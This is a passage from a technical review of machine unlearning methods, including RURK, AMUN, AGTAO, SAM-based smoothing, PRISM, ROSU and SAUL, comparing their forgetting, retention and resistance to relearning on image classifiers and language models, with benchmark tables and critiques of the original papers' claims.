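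### Residual knowledge on perturbed images

*The Unseen Threat* measures how much an unlearned image classifier still recognises near a forget sample. For a forget image $x$ with label $y$, its residual knowledge is the ratio

$$r_\rho(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]}$$

where $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ is the retrained reference and $x'$ is a random copy of $x$ within distance $\rho$. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 noisy copies and the reference recognises 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model still recognises more than it should. The score for a forget set is the average over its images.

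The paper treats a ratio below 1 as more tolerable and wrongly claims that a ratio of exactly 1 requires two identical models. Two models can each recognise 75 copies without recognising the same ones. The ratio is also undefined when the reference recognises none of the copies, which is normal after a whole class is removed.

This second problem probably hides some residual knowledge. For a model unlearned by a method that adds noise to its training updates, the paper reports that 8.5% of the CIFAR-10 forget images have a ratio above 1 at a noise level of 0.013, and none do at a noise level of zero. But the published error and disagreement rates imply that, even at zero, this model recognised at least 4.8% of the forget images that the reference got wrong. The count seems to leave out images whose ratio has a zero denominator, which are the clearest cases of residual knowledge.

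#### Whether residual knowledge is inevitable

The paper argues that an unlearned model and a retrained one will inevitably disagree near some inputs, even when the unlearning method has a formal guarantee. The guarantee is that the probability of any outcome under unlearning is within a factor of $e^\epsilon$ of its probability under retraining, apart from a small allowance $p$.

The argument relies on a fact about spheres in many dimensions. If a region covers half of a sphere, then almost every other point on the sphere is close to it. Put all inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The share of the sphere within distance $\rho$ of the region is at least

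$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)\rho^2/2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For $\rho = 0.03$ the share is at least 84%, and for $\rho = 0.1$ it is all but about one in seven million. If the two models disagree on half of the sphere, nearly every input therefore has a disagreement close by. Combining this with the guarantee, the paper concludes that a disagreement at or near a given input occurs with probability at least

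$$\frac{2p}{1-e^{-\epsilon}}\left\{1 - O\!\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-2\epsilon-(d-1)\rho^2/2}\right]\right\}$$

The result is much weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.00001$, the first factor is about one in 32,000. The proof also treats an upper limit on how often the guarantee fails as the actual frequency.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the models disagree on at least half of all inputs, which the paper describes as easy to satisfy with more than two classes. This may be true of the whole sphere, which consists almost entirely of meaningless images, but on the real CIFAR-10 forget images the original model and the reference disagreed only 10% of the time. Real images are such a tiny part of the sphere that they could all be exceptions. The theorem also counts cases where the reference is right and the unlearned model is wrong,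 which aren't residual knowledge. The measurements are better evidence of residual knowledge than the theorem is.

#### The RURK penalty

To reduce residual knowledge, the paper proposes a fine-tuning method called RURK (robust unlearning against residual knowledge). It minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{D_r}\ell(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{D_f}\kappa(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\kappa$ is the average loss on perturbed copies that the model still recognises. The first term preserves performance on the retain set, and the second pushes the loss up on the recognised copies. This is gradient ascent with a retain loss, applied to a neighbourhood, so the forgetting term still has no floor.

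In the main experiments, RURK skips the search and draws one noisy copy of each forget image, which it uses whether or not the model recognises it. This makes RURK closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training. The published algorithm also includes a forget loss on the unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 this loss has a weight of 0.03, about 67 times the weight of the loss on noisy copies (0.00045). The algorithm's last line adds the gradient where it should subtract it.

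The table shows percentages for the paper's three benchmarks. Small CIFAR-5 has 200 training images from each of five classes, and ImageNet-100 has 1,300 larger photographs from each of 100 classes. Gradient difference, which the paper calls NegGrad+, is the closest comparison because it uses the same losses without the noisy copies.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on forget set | Retained accuracy | Held-out test accuracy |
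|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-5, half a class removed | Retrained reference | 91.67 | 99.96 | 94.80 |
| | Gradient difference | 75.00 | 96.78 | 89.77 |
| | RURK | 94.33 | 99.52 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10, half a class removed | Retrained reference | 90.53 | 100.00 | 93.30 |
| | Gradient difference | 86.00 | 99.28 | 92.02 |
| | RURK | 85.37 | 99.55 | 92.60 |
| ImageNet-100, half a class removed | Retrained reference | 87.38 | 75.06 | 68.44 |
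| | Gradient difference | 59.33 | 81.86 | 73.53 |
| | RURK | 88.38 | 83.09 | 75.19 |
| Small CIFAR-5, whole class removed | Retrained reference | 0 | 99.79 | 93.33 |
| | Gradient difference | 80.17 | 99.50 | 93.83 |
| | RURK | 12.83 | 98.58 | 93.71 |
| CIFAR-10, whole class removed | Retrained reference | 0 | 100.00 | 93.89 |
| | Gradient difference | 42.81 | 99.93 | 94.30 |
| | RURK | 4.48 | 99.80 | 93.93 |

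RURK had the smallest average gap from the reference on all three benchmarks when half a class was removed. On CIFAR-10, it beat gradient difference by only 0.06 points, and the two methods weighted forgetting differently (0.03 for RURK and 0.001 for gradient difference), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noisy copies. When whole classes were removed, retraining only the last layers of the network came closer to the reference than RURK.

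The ImageNet-100 reference model was probably undertrained. Its retained accuracy was almost six points below the original model's 80.75%, and retraining without 0.5% of the images should not have caused so large a drop.

An ablation on small CIFAR-5 gives better evidence about the noise, because it varies the noise level while keeping the weights fixed. Without noise, the model still recognised every forget image. At a noise level of 0.03 it recognised 94.33%, close to the reference, and held-out test accuracy fell from 95.10% to 93.83%. At 0.10 it recognised 70.33%, and test accuracy fell to 87.80%. Noise therefore strengthened forgetting, though a larger weight on the unaltered images might have done the same.

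The paper also tested actual searches for worst-case changes on small CIFAR-5. A one-step search reduced the average gap from 2.60 to 1.64 points, but a ten-step search raised it to 3.73 and left the model recognising 99.33% of the forget images. These runs trained the model towards a random wrong label, which is not the objective printed in the paper. The attack score, which makes up a quarter of the gap, varied by 11 to 15 points between runs, so the ranking of the searches is uncertain.

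#### Results on the perturbed copies

The most direct test is how often each model recognises noisy copies of the forget images. The table shows these percentages for CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of copies on which the model's answer differed from the reference's.

| Model | No noise | Noise 0.013 | Noise 0.022 | Noise 0.031 | Disagreement at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 83.4 | 25.9 |
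| Retrained reference | 89.8 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 0 |
| Noisy updates | 86.4 | 49.9 | 19.3 | 9.1 | 80.1 |
| RURK | 88.9 | 76.7 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 53.1 |

The original model recognised more of the noisy copies than the reference did, and RURK recognised far fewer. At the highest noise level, the gaps were ten points and 35 points. The original model also agreed with the reference more often than RURK did at every noise level in the published results. On small CIFAR-5, RURK was closer to the reference, recognising 59% of the copies at the highest noise level against the reference's 69%.

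RURK removes residual knowledge on CIFAR-10 by overshooting. This may be acceptable if the only goal is to prevent recognition, for example when someone has left a face-recognition payment system. For a privacy request, unusually poor recognition of noisy copies of a deleted photograph could reveal that the photograph was in the training data. The paper doesn't report accuracy on noisy copies of retained images, so it isn't clear whether RURK caused damage only around the forget set or made the model more sensitive to noise in general. Measuring that accuracy could also be useful alongside OU@ε, which measures damage near a forgotten class.

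### Fine-tuning on adversarial examples of the forget samples

Unlike RURK, which looks for nearby images that the model still recognises, AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning) looks for the nearest images that the model already gets wrong. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) introduced the method in *AMUN*, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) developed it further in a doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*.

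A retrained model still gets most forget images right, but with less confidence than images from its training data. AMUN therefore tries to lower confidence without forcing errors:

1. For each forget image, search within a small radius for a changed copy that the model mislabels. If there is none, double the radius and search again.
2. Give the copy the wrong label that the model already predicts for it.
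3. Fine-tune the model on these copies, the forget images with their correct labels, and the retain set if it is available.

When the forget set is very large, leaving the original forget images out of the third step worked somewhat better.

#### Why the effect stays local

Random relabelling conflicts with what the model has learned from similar images. AMUN's copies don't create this conflict, because the model already gives them the wrong label and fine-tuning only makes it more certain of that label. The forget image is very close to its copy but has a different label, so the model can't easily be confident about both. Other training images are usually much farther from the forget image than the copy is, which limits the effect on them.

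For example, suppose that a model chooses between two labels, and that the log-odds of the correct one can change by at most 20 per unit of distance. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds at the copy to −1, a probability of 27%, and the copy is 0.15 away from the forget image, then the log-odds at the forget image can be at most −1 + 20 × 0.15 = 2, a probability of 88%. At that confidence, the model still answers correctly, as the reference would.

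Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues derive a related bound on the distance between the weights of the unlearned model, $\theta'$, and those of the reference, $\theta_r$, after one update:

$$\|\theta'-\theta_r\|^2 \le \|\theta_o-\theta_r\|^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}(Ls - C)$$

Here $\theta_o$ are the original weights, $s$ is the distance from the forget image to its copy, $L$ limits how fast the model's output can change, and $\beta$ describes how smooth the loss is. $C$ is larger when the copy also misleads the reference. The bound guarantees progress only if $C$ exceeds $Ls$, which is easier to achieve with close copies and smooth models. It assumes the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of neural networks, so it indicates which factors are important but guarantees nothing for the image classifiers in the experiments.

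#### Results

The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and repeated every comparison 27 times. The attack score measures how well an attack distinguishes forget images from unseen test images, and a score of 50 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Share forgotten, data available | Method | Accuracy on forget set | Retained accuracy | Held-out test accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
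| 10% | Retraining | 94.49 | 100.00 | 94.33 | 50.00 |
| 10%, all data | SalUn | 96.25 | 98.14 | 93.06 | 50.88 |
| | AMUN | 95.45 | 99.57 | 93.45 | 50.18 |
| 10%, forget set only | SalUn | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.47 | 61.09 |
| | AMUN | 94.28 | 97.47 | 91.67 | 52.24 |
| 50% | Retraining | 92.09 | 100.00 | 91.85 | 50.01 |
| 50%, all data | SalUn | 96.68 | 99.89 | 91.97 | 50.86 |
| | AMUN | 93.50 | 99.71 | 92.39 | 49.99 |
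| 50%, forget set only | SalUn | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.59 | 62.45 |
| | AMUN | 92.77 | 95.66 | 89.43 | 52.60 |

With all the data, AMUN's average gap from the reference was 0.62 points when forgetting 10% of the images and 0.33 points when forgetting 50%, compared with 1.44 and 1.36 for SalUn. Without the retain set, SalUn barely forgot anything, while AMUN came close to the reference on the forget set but lost 2.5 points of retained accuracy at 10% and 4.3 points at 50%.

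Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tried three substitutes for the adversarial copies: the original images with the same wrong labels, the copies with different wrong labels, and random images at the same distance. All three reduced test accuracy more than AMUN did, especially without the retain set, so both the copy's position and its label matter. A weaker search gave worse results because the copies it found were further away.

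These are among the best results of any technique covered so far, but they were measured only on the forget images themselves, not on other perturbed copies. AMUN also makes the model more confident in a wrong answer at one point near each deleted image, and there is no particular reason to expect this of a retrained model. Measuring residual knowledge after AMUN would show whether this leaves a detectable trace.

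To forget whole classes, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny uses a different method that needs no adversarial examples. It divides the forgotten class's probability among the remaining classes, giving more to similar ones, to imitate a model that never saw the class. On CIFAR-10, its gap from retraining was 19% smaller than the best earlier method's on one membership attack and 46% smaller on another.

### Hidden-state attacks on language models

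Small changes are harder to define for text, because changing a word can change the meaning. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore perturbs hidden states instead. It combines adversarial gating training (AGT), which searches for worst-case perturbations and controls when the search runs, with adaptive orthogonality (AO), which protects retained behaviour. Its forget loss is a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model.

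For each forget sample, the inner step makes four small adjustments to the hidden state at one layer, each in the direction that most increases the unlearning loss. Each number in the hidden state can change only by a limited amount. The outer step then trains the model to withhold the answer despite these changes. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the tenth layer worked best.

Li and colleagues compared the changes that the search found with vectors for names in the forget set and in the retain set. The changes had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the forget names and were nearly perpendicular to the retain names. Random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular to both, so the search finds the few relevant directions that noise would miss.

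#### The delayed start and the orthogonality penalty

Unlearning is unstable at first because the weights are changing quickly, and an attack then can make the model collapse. Li and colleagues run the first of five passes through the data without an attack. After that, they apply the attack only when the size of the gradient is below 60% of its value at the end of the first pass.

The orthogonality penalty deals with conflicts between forgetting and retention. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, an update that helps one harms the other. The method then adds the penalty

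$$R = \frac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}$$

and otherwise adds nothing. The penalty is 1 when the gradients point in opposite directions and 0.5 just past a right angle. Minimising it steers the model towards weights where the two goals no longer conflict. This requires differentiating the gradients themselves, which takes extra computation on top of the inner search.

#### What the tests found

The table shows results after unlearning 10% of the authors in TOFU. Forget quality is given as a logarithm, so values closer to zero are better. Memorisation averages four measures of how much of the stored answers the model still produces. SimNPO includes a retain loss here. Latent adversarial training is an earlier method that also attacks hidden states.

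| Model | Forget quality | Memorisation | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −46.91 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| SimNPO | −13.96 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| RMU | −14.20 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Latent adversarial training | −12.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| AGTAO | −9.43 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

AGTAO preserved utility and fluency better than the other methods while removing more of the stored answers. But it removed more than retraining does (the retrained reference model scored 0.29 on memorisation). Its forget quality corresponds to a p-value below 0.0001, so a statistical test could still easily tell it from the reference. At least one figure in the published comparison is wrong. It lists a memorisation score of 1.44 for a version of gradient ascent, but the score is an average of four measures that run from 0 to 1,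 so it can't exceed 1.

The test on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge includes a useful set of retained neighbours, the ordinary computer security questions in MMLU. The model was Zephyr-7B.

| Method | Hazardous cybersecurity questions | MMLU | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 44.0 | 58.1 | 65 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 45 |
| Latent adversarial training | 26.4 | 55.9 | 46 |
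| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 68 |

The other two methods lost about 20 points on ordinary computer security, while AGTAO lost none. This is the strongest evidence here that a worst-case method can avoid over-forgetting. AGTAO preserved knowledge less completely when the model had to forget a set of books. The model's score on questions about retained material fell from 0.51 to 0.42, while the retrained reference model scored 0.52.

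#### The ablations

Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method on TOFU.

| Version | Forget quality | Memorisation | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGTAO | −9.43 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| No orthogonality penalty | −10.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Strict projection instead of the penalty | −11.39 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| No gate on the attack | −20.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| No adversarial training | −31.59 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

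The penalty protected general performance. Without it, utility fell from 0.59 to 0.39, while forgetting hardly changed. Forcing the gradients to be exactly perpendicular gave a utility of 0.47. The gate helped the model forget. When attacks ran from the beginning, the model kept most of what it had memorised.

The last row, without adversarial training, is hard to interpret because memorisation was 0.94, slightly higher than before any unlearning. SimNPO with a retain loss uses nearly the same forget loss and reached 0.20, so a base method can forget without attacks. Perhaps the orthogonality penalty blocked forgetting in this version, or the run failed. Either way, the difference between 0.94 and 0.01 is much larger than what the attacks would add to a working base method. Replacing the search with random noise of the same size would show whether the search is worth the extra computation.

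### Unlearning from a model that already had adversarial training

An operator may also receive a deletion request for a model that was adversarially trained from the start. *MUter* (2023) was an early attempt to handle this case. Ordinary methods for estimating a sample's influence on the weights treat the sample as fixed. In adversarial training, however, the model trains on perturbed copies of the sample, and these copies depend on the current weights. MUter's correction to the weights accounts for the sample's influence through these copies, which complicates the calculation.

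Later results suggest that unlearning can still work well on robust models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that AMUN remained effective on adversarially trained classifiers. They also tested models made robust by limiting how fast their outputs can change. AMUN used only the forget set, which was 10% of CIFAR-10.

| Model | Attack: forget or test image | Attack: retained or forget image | Held-out test accuracy |
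|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained robust model | 49.95 | 54.08 | 89.01 |
| AMUN on a robust model | 49.55 | 54.01 | 87.55 |

The attacks gave almost the same results for AMUN as for retraining. More than 97% of the adversarial copies were further from their originals than in ordinary models. This should make AMUN less local, but the smoother outputs seem to have compensated. Even the retrained robust model responded to its training images much as it did to unseen ones, so there was less to remove. Robustness lowered test accuracy by about five percentage points compared with an ordinary retrained model.

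Unlearning may still be harder in robust models, because adversarial training teaches a model to recognise images close to each training image as well as the image itself, which leaves more to undo around the forget samples. *The Unseen Threat* leaves open whether this increases residual knowledge. A fair test would need a reference model that was also adversarially trained.

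## Smoothing the forget loss over the model's weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains against worst-case changes to the weights instead of the inputs or hidden states, so the neighbourhood consists of slightly different models. It succeeds if the forgetting persists after further training, which matters when a developer fine-tunes an unlearned model for a new task or when outsiders can download the weights and train them.

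Forgetting can survive training without reaching similar inputs. A model might keep failing on the exact forget questions however much anyone fine-tunes it, and still answer a rewording. Some overlap exists, though, which is easiest to see in a single linear layer with weights $W$ and input $h$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the layer's output by $W\delta$. The weight change

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,h^\top}{\|h\|^2}$$

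has exactly the same effect on that input, and its size is $\|W\delta\|/\|h\|$. Protection against every weight change up to size $\rho$ therefore also covers input changes that move the layer's output by up to $\rho$ times the length of $h$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the value that Fan and colleagues used against relearning, this is 1% of the length of $h$. A rewording probably moves the output much further.

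### From the worst weight change to a slope penalty

Fan and colleagues use the same worst-case objective as adversarial training, but $\delta$ is now a change to the weights that represents relearning:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

For a small change, the forget loss is approximately $\ell_f(\theta) + \delta^\top g$, where $g$ is its gradient at $\theta$. The product $\delta^\top g$ is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

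$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Putting this back into the forget loss gives

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\frac{g^\top g}{\|g\|} = \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

SAM therefore minimises the forget loss plus $\rho$ times its slope. Suppose two models both have a forget loss of 0.1, but the slope is 50 for one and 2 for the other. With $\rho = 0.01$, their penalised losses are 0.60 and 0.12, so the second is much better under SAM's objective.

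Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss on some forget samples.
2. Move the weights temporarily by $\rho$ along that gradient.
3. Compute the forget gradient again at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights, compute the retain gradient there, and update with both.

This takes three gradient computations per update instead of two. The exact gradient of the penalty also includes a term with $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the forget loss, but practical versions of SAM leave that term out.

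Fan and colleagues also argue that SAM drives the curvature along the gradient, $\|Hg\|/\|g\|$, towards zero, but their derivation doesn't show this. The penalised forget loss stops changing when $g + \rho Hg/\|g\| = 0$, which only requires the gradient and the curvature term to cancel.

The guarantee also covers a very small region, with a radius of 0.01. If fine-tuning changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001, the model moves a Euclidean distance of about 0.84, or 84 times that radius. Any protection against real relearning must come from SAM's effect on the loss outside this region, which only experiments can measure.

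Fan and colleagues tried four other ways to smooth the forget loss:

- Randomized smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights.
- The gradient penalty adds $\rho\|g\|$ to the loss directly.
- Curvature regularization penalises how much the gradient changes after a small step along itself.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of several checkpoints from the unlearning run.

### Results after relearning

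In the main experiments, Fan and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The unlearning score is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so guessing would score 0.75. The original model scores about 0.36. To test relearning, they trained the unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 forget samples, with one pass through them unless the table lists a different number, and averaged each result over five random draws of samples.

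| Method | MMLU | No relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO with curvature regularization | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
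| NPO with weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

SAM slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. After 20 samples, NPO with SAM kept about nine-tenths of its improvement over the original model, compared with just over half for plain NPO. After 60 samples, it kept about a quarter, and plain NPO kept almost nothing.

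SAM had a small and inconsistent effect on general knowledge. MMLU fell by two points with NPO, rose by three with gradient difference and didn't change with RMU. NPO itself lowered MMLU more than adding SAM did, from the original model's 0.58. Fan and colleagues don't report a separate score for related knowledge the model should keep, such as answers to harmless biology questions.

RMU benefited least from SAM. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU updates only three of the model's 32 layers, while relearning can change all of them. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 during unlearning gave more protection than perturbing only the three RMU updates. An operator who combines SAM with a method that edits a few layers should therefore perturb more layers than the method edits.

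NPO with SAM also resisted relearning better than plain NPO when the further training used 60 samples of unrelated material, such as news articles or mathematics problems. The protection was weaker on copyrighted text. After relearning, the model trained with plain NPO scored 56.57 for reproducing BBC news articles and the model trained with NPO and SAM scored 51.47, compared with 58.29 for the original model.

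#### Choosing the radius

Fan and colleagues tested three radii on the Harry Potter books. Before relearning, every version scored zero on both reproducing the text and answering questions about the books. The original model scored 67.01 on the retain-set questions.

| Radius $\rho$ | Retain-set questions | Text reproduced after relearning | Questions about the books after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
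| No SAM | 34.71 | 67.52 | 45.33 |
| 0.001 | 37.41 | 70.90 | 42.50 |
| 0.01 | 35.48 | 58.38 | 38.33 |
| 0.1 | 23.91 | 52.96 | 40.52 |

With a radius of 0.1, the model had forgotten as completely as the others before relearning, and afterwards it reproduced less of the text than any other version. These scores contradict the paper's statement that this radius prevents the model from forgetting effectively. The large radius did damage retained knowledge, which fell by about a third. An operator should therefore check the retain set as well as the relearning scores when choosing the radius $\rho$. The best value also won't transfer directly to another model, since the same radius spreads over a different number of weights.

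#### Hallucinated objects in image captions

In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in models that describe pictures. They wanted to stop the models from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture, rather than remove the influence of particular samples. The base method, EFUF, uses gradient ascent on phrases that describe nonexistent objects and ordinary training on accurate descriptions. Their new method, SARE, applies SAM only to the gradient ascent loss.

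The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one nonexistent object, so lower is better. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Model | Method | After unlearning | After relearning on 140 samples | After LoRA fine-tuning | With altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B (originally 49.4) | EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| | SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 39.9 |
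| mPLUG-Owl-7B (originally 69.6) | EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| | SARE | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 | 37.5 |

Relearning undid almost all of EFUF's improvement on LLaVA and barely affected SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, relearning worsened both methods' results, but SARE's by about half as much as EFUF's. SARE also started from a lower rate on both models, so some of its advantage may come from stronger unlearning rather than smoother weights.

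SARE didn't damage the captions much. Compared with EFUF, their word overlap with human-written captions rose slightly, while their informativeness fell by 1.4 points on LLaVA and 0.4 on mPLUG-Owl.

### What altered prompts can show about new inputs

Fan and colleagues also placed automatically generated text in front of the biology questions. This lowered plain NPO's unlearning score considerably, but did not lower the scores of NPO with SAM or NPO with randomized smoothing. They attribute the difference to the first few words of each answer. After plain NPO, the model's probabilities for these words were still close to the original model's, so a prompt that got the answer started could recover the rest. Smoothing also changed the probabilities for these first words.

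This shows that smoothing over the weights can affect behaviour on altered inputs. The questions kept their wording, though, so this is closer to a test of whether extra text can undo the forgetting than of whether the forgetting holds when a question is reworded.

The published answers also suggest a less favourable explanation. In one example, the model unlearned with SAM produced only a repeated letter, even without the added text. A model that breaks down whenever a question resembles the forget set will also resist altered prompts. A model retrained without the forget set would more likely give a fluent guess. Accuracy on harmless biology questions would show how far the breakdown spreads.

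In Fang and colleagues' tests, smoother weights protected against altered prompts when the model wrote captions but not when it answered yes-or-no questions. Altered prompts did less harm to SARE's captions than to EFUF's, as the table above shows. But on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, altered prompts lowered SARE's accuracy on LLaVA from 86.7% to 67.7% and EFUF's from 85.9% to 68.5%. On mPLUG-Owl, SARE also ended up slightly below EFUF.

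### Protecting retained behaviour

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, found a more serious drawback than Fan and colleagues did. When they continued unlearning the Harry Potter books with NPO and SAM, performance on the retain set fell almost to zero after a certain number of steps, as it did with gradient ascent.

NPO's updates normally shrink as the forgotten answer becomes less likely, which keeps training stable. SAM may slow this shrinking because it computes each update at temporarily moved weights, where the forgotten answer is more likely again. If so, the number of steps matters as much as the radius, and an operator should stop once forgetting is sufficient.

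#### Smoothing hidden states and weights together

Yan and colleagues propose PRISM, which smooths in both places:

1. Train a probe to distinguish the hidden states of harmful and harmless text. Include the worst small changes to those states in its training.
2. Freeze the probe and train the language model until the hidden states of forget samples fall well inside the region that the probe labels harmless.
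3. Combine this loss with an NPO-like forget loss and apply SAM to the sum.
4. Reduce conflicts between the forget and retain gradients at each update.

The fourth step is meant to preserve retained performance. Unlike AGTAO, PRISM attacks only the probe's inputs, before unlearning starts. Yan and colleagues report that on WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark of news articles and books), PRISM resisted relearning and altered prompts better than earlier methods, with a better balance between forgetting and retention. However, a hidden state that the probe classifies as harmless may still carry the forgotten fact in a form the probe doesn't detect.

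#### Steps that leave the retain loss alone

ROSU, the method introduced in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026), also uses worst-case weight changes. It builds on Unlearning-Aware Minimization (UAM), which temporarily moves the weights towards more forgetting and then reduces the retain loss at the new position. SAM moves the weights towards remembering instead. Neither UAM nor ROSU directly trains a model to resist relearning.

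Like AGTAO's orthogonality penalty, ROSU addresses conflicts between forgetting and retention. Here $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set and the retain set. ROSU removes the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_r$ and uses what is left:

$$q = g_f - \frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r, \qquad \delta = \rho\,\frac{q}{\|q\|}$$

The step $\delta$ is perpendicular to the retain gradient, so to a first approximation it leaves the retain loss unchanged. If the cosine between the forget and retain gradients is 0.6, the forget loss still rises at 80% of the maximum rate. ROSU uses this direction for the temporary move and again for the forgetting step, which is larger.

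Cai and colleagues found that the gradients were far more alike when the forget set was a random tenth of the images than when it was a whole class, as expected, since random forget images resemble the retained images. The table shows percentages for the random tenth. The last column is the share of forget images that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen.

| Data | Method | Accuracy on forget set | Retained accuracy | Held-out test accuracy | Taken for unseen |
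|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retraining | 95.11 | 99.99 | 94.38 | 11.61 |
| | UAM | 96.25 | 99.79 | 93.29 | 8.02 |
| | ROSU | 95.13 | 99.84 | 94.29 | 7.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retraining | 77.70 | 99.98 | 76.66 | 47.39 |
| | UAM | 78.16 | 99.86 | 74.70 | 38.55 |
| | ROSU | 77.98 | 99.78 | 76.85 | 41.37 |

ROSU came very close to retraining on all three accuracy measures. Its advantage over UAM was mainly in held-out test accuracy, which was 1.0 and 2.2 points higher, since UAM had already kept retained accuracy above 99.7%. The attack still distinguished both methods from retraining, so matching accuracies doesn't mean the influence of the images is gone. ROSU took about three minutes, compared with 34 for retraining.

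On the hazardous-knowledge test, MMLU accuracy was 0.581 before unlearning, 0.570 after ROSU and 0.564 after UAM. ROSU also had slightly lower accuracy than UAM on the biology questions. The perpendicular step alone isn't enough to protect retention. When Cai and colleagues removed the correction that lowers the retain loss, ROSU still forgot but damaged retained performance in every setting. Their main comparisons don't include relearning or reworded questions.

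#### Stopping once the model has forgotten enough

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, address the lack of a stopping point directly. They minimise the retain loss on condition that the prediction loss on the forget set reaches a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta L_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f(\theta) \ge \alpha$$

A controller enforces the condition through a weight $\lambda$ on forgetting, which it updates after every batch:

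$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu(\alpha - L_f)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 10$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a forget loss of 8 raises $\lambda$ to 0.4, and a loss of 12 lowers it to 0. When $\lambda$ is 0, forgetting stops and the model trains only on the retain set, unless the forget loss later drops below the threshold.

SAUL applies SAM to both losses. It trains the model so that the retain loss stays low even at the nearby weights where it is highest, and the forget loss stays high even at the nearby weights where it is lowest. It also keeps separate optimizer histories for the two goals, so that large forgetting steps don't distort the retention steps.

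On TOFU, Choi and colleagues removed 1% of the authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They had GPT-5.1 judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and combined the scores for retained authors, real authors and world facts into one utility score. The model scored 81.9 before unlearning, 72.8 after SAUL and 55.2 after their version of Fan and colleagues' method.

Questions about real authors are the closest test of retained neighbours here. The original model answered 81.4% of them correctly, compared with 71.4% after SAUL and 50.2% after Fan and colleagues' method. Smoothing only the forget loss, as Fan and colleagues' method does, was therefore associated with heavy over-forgetting, which SAUL reduced but did not eliminate.

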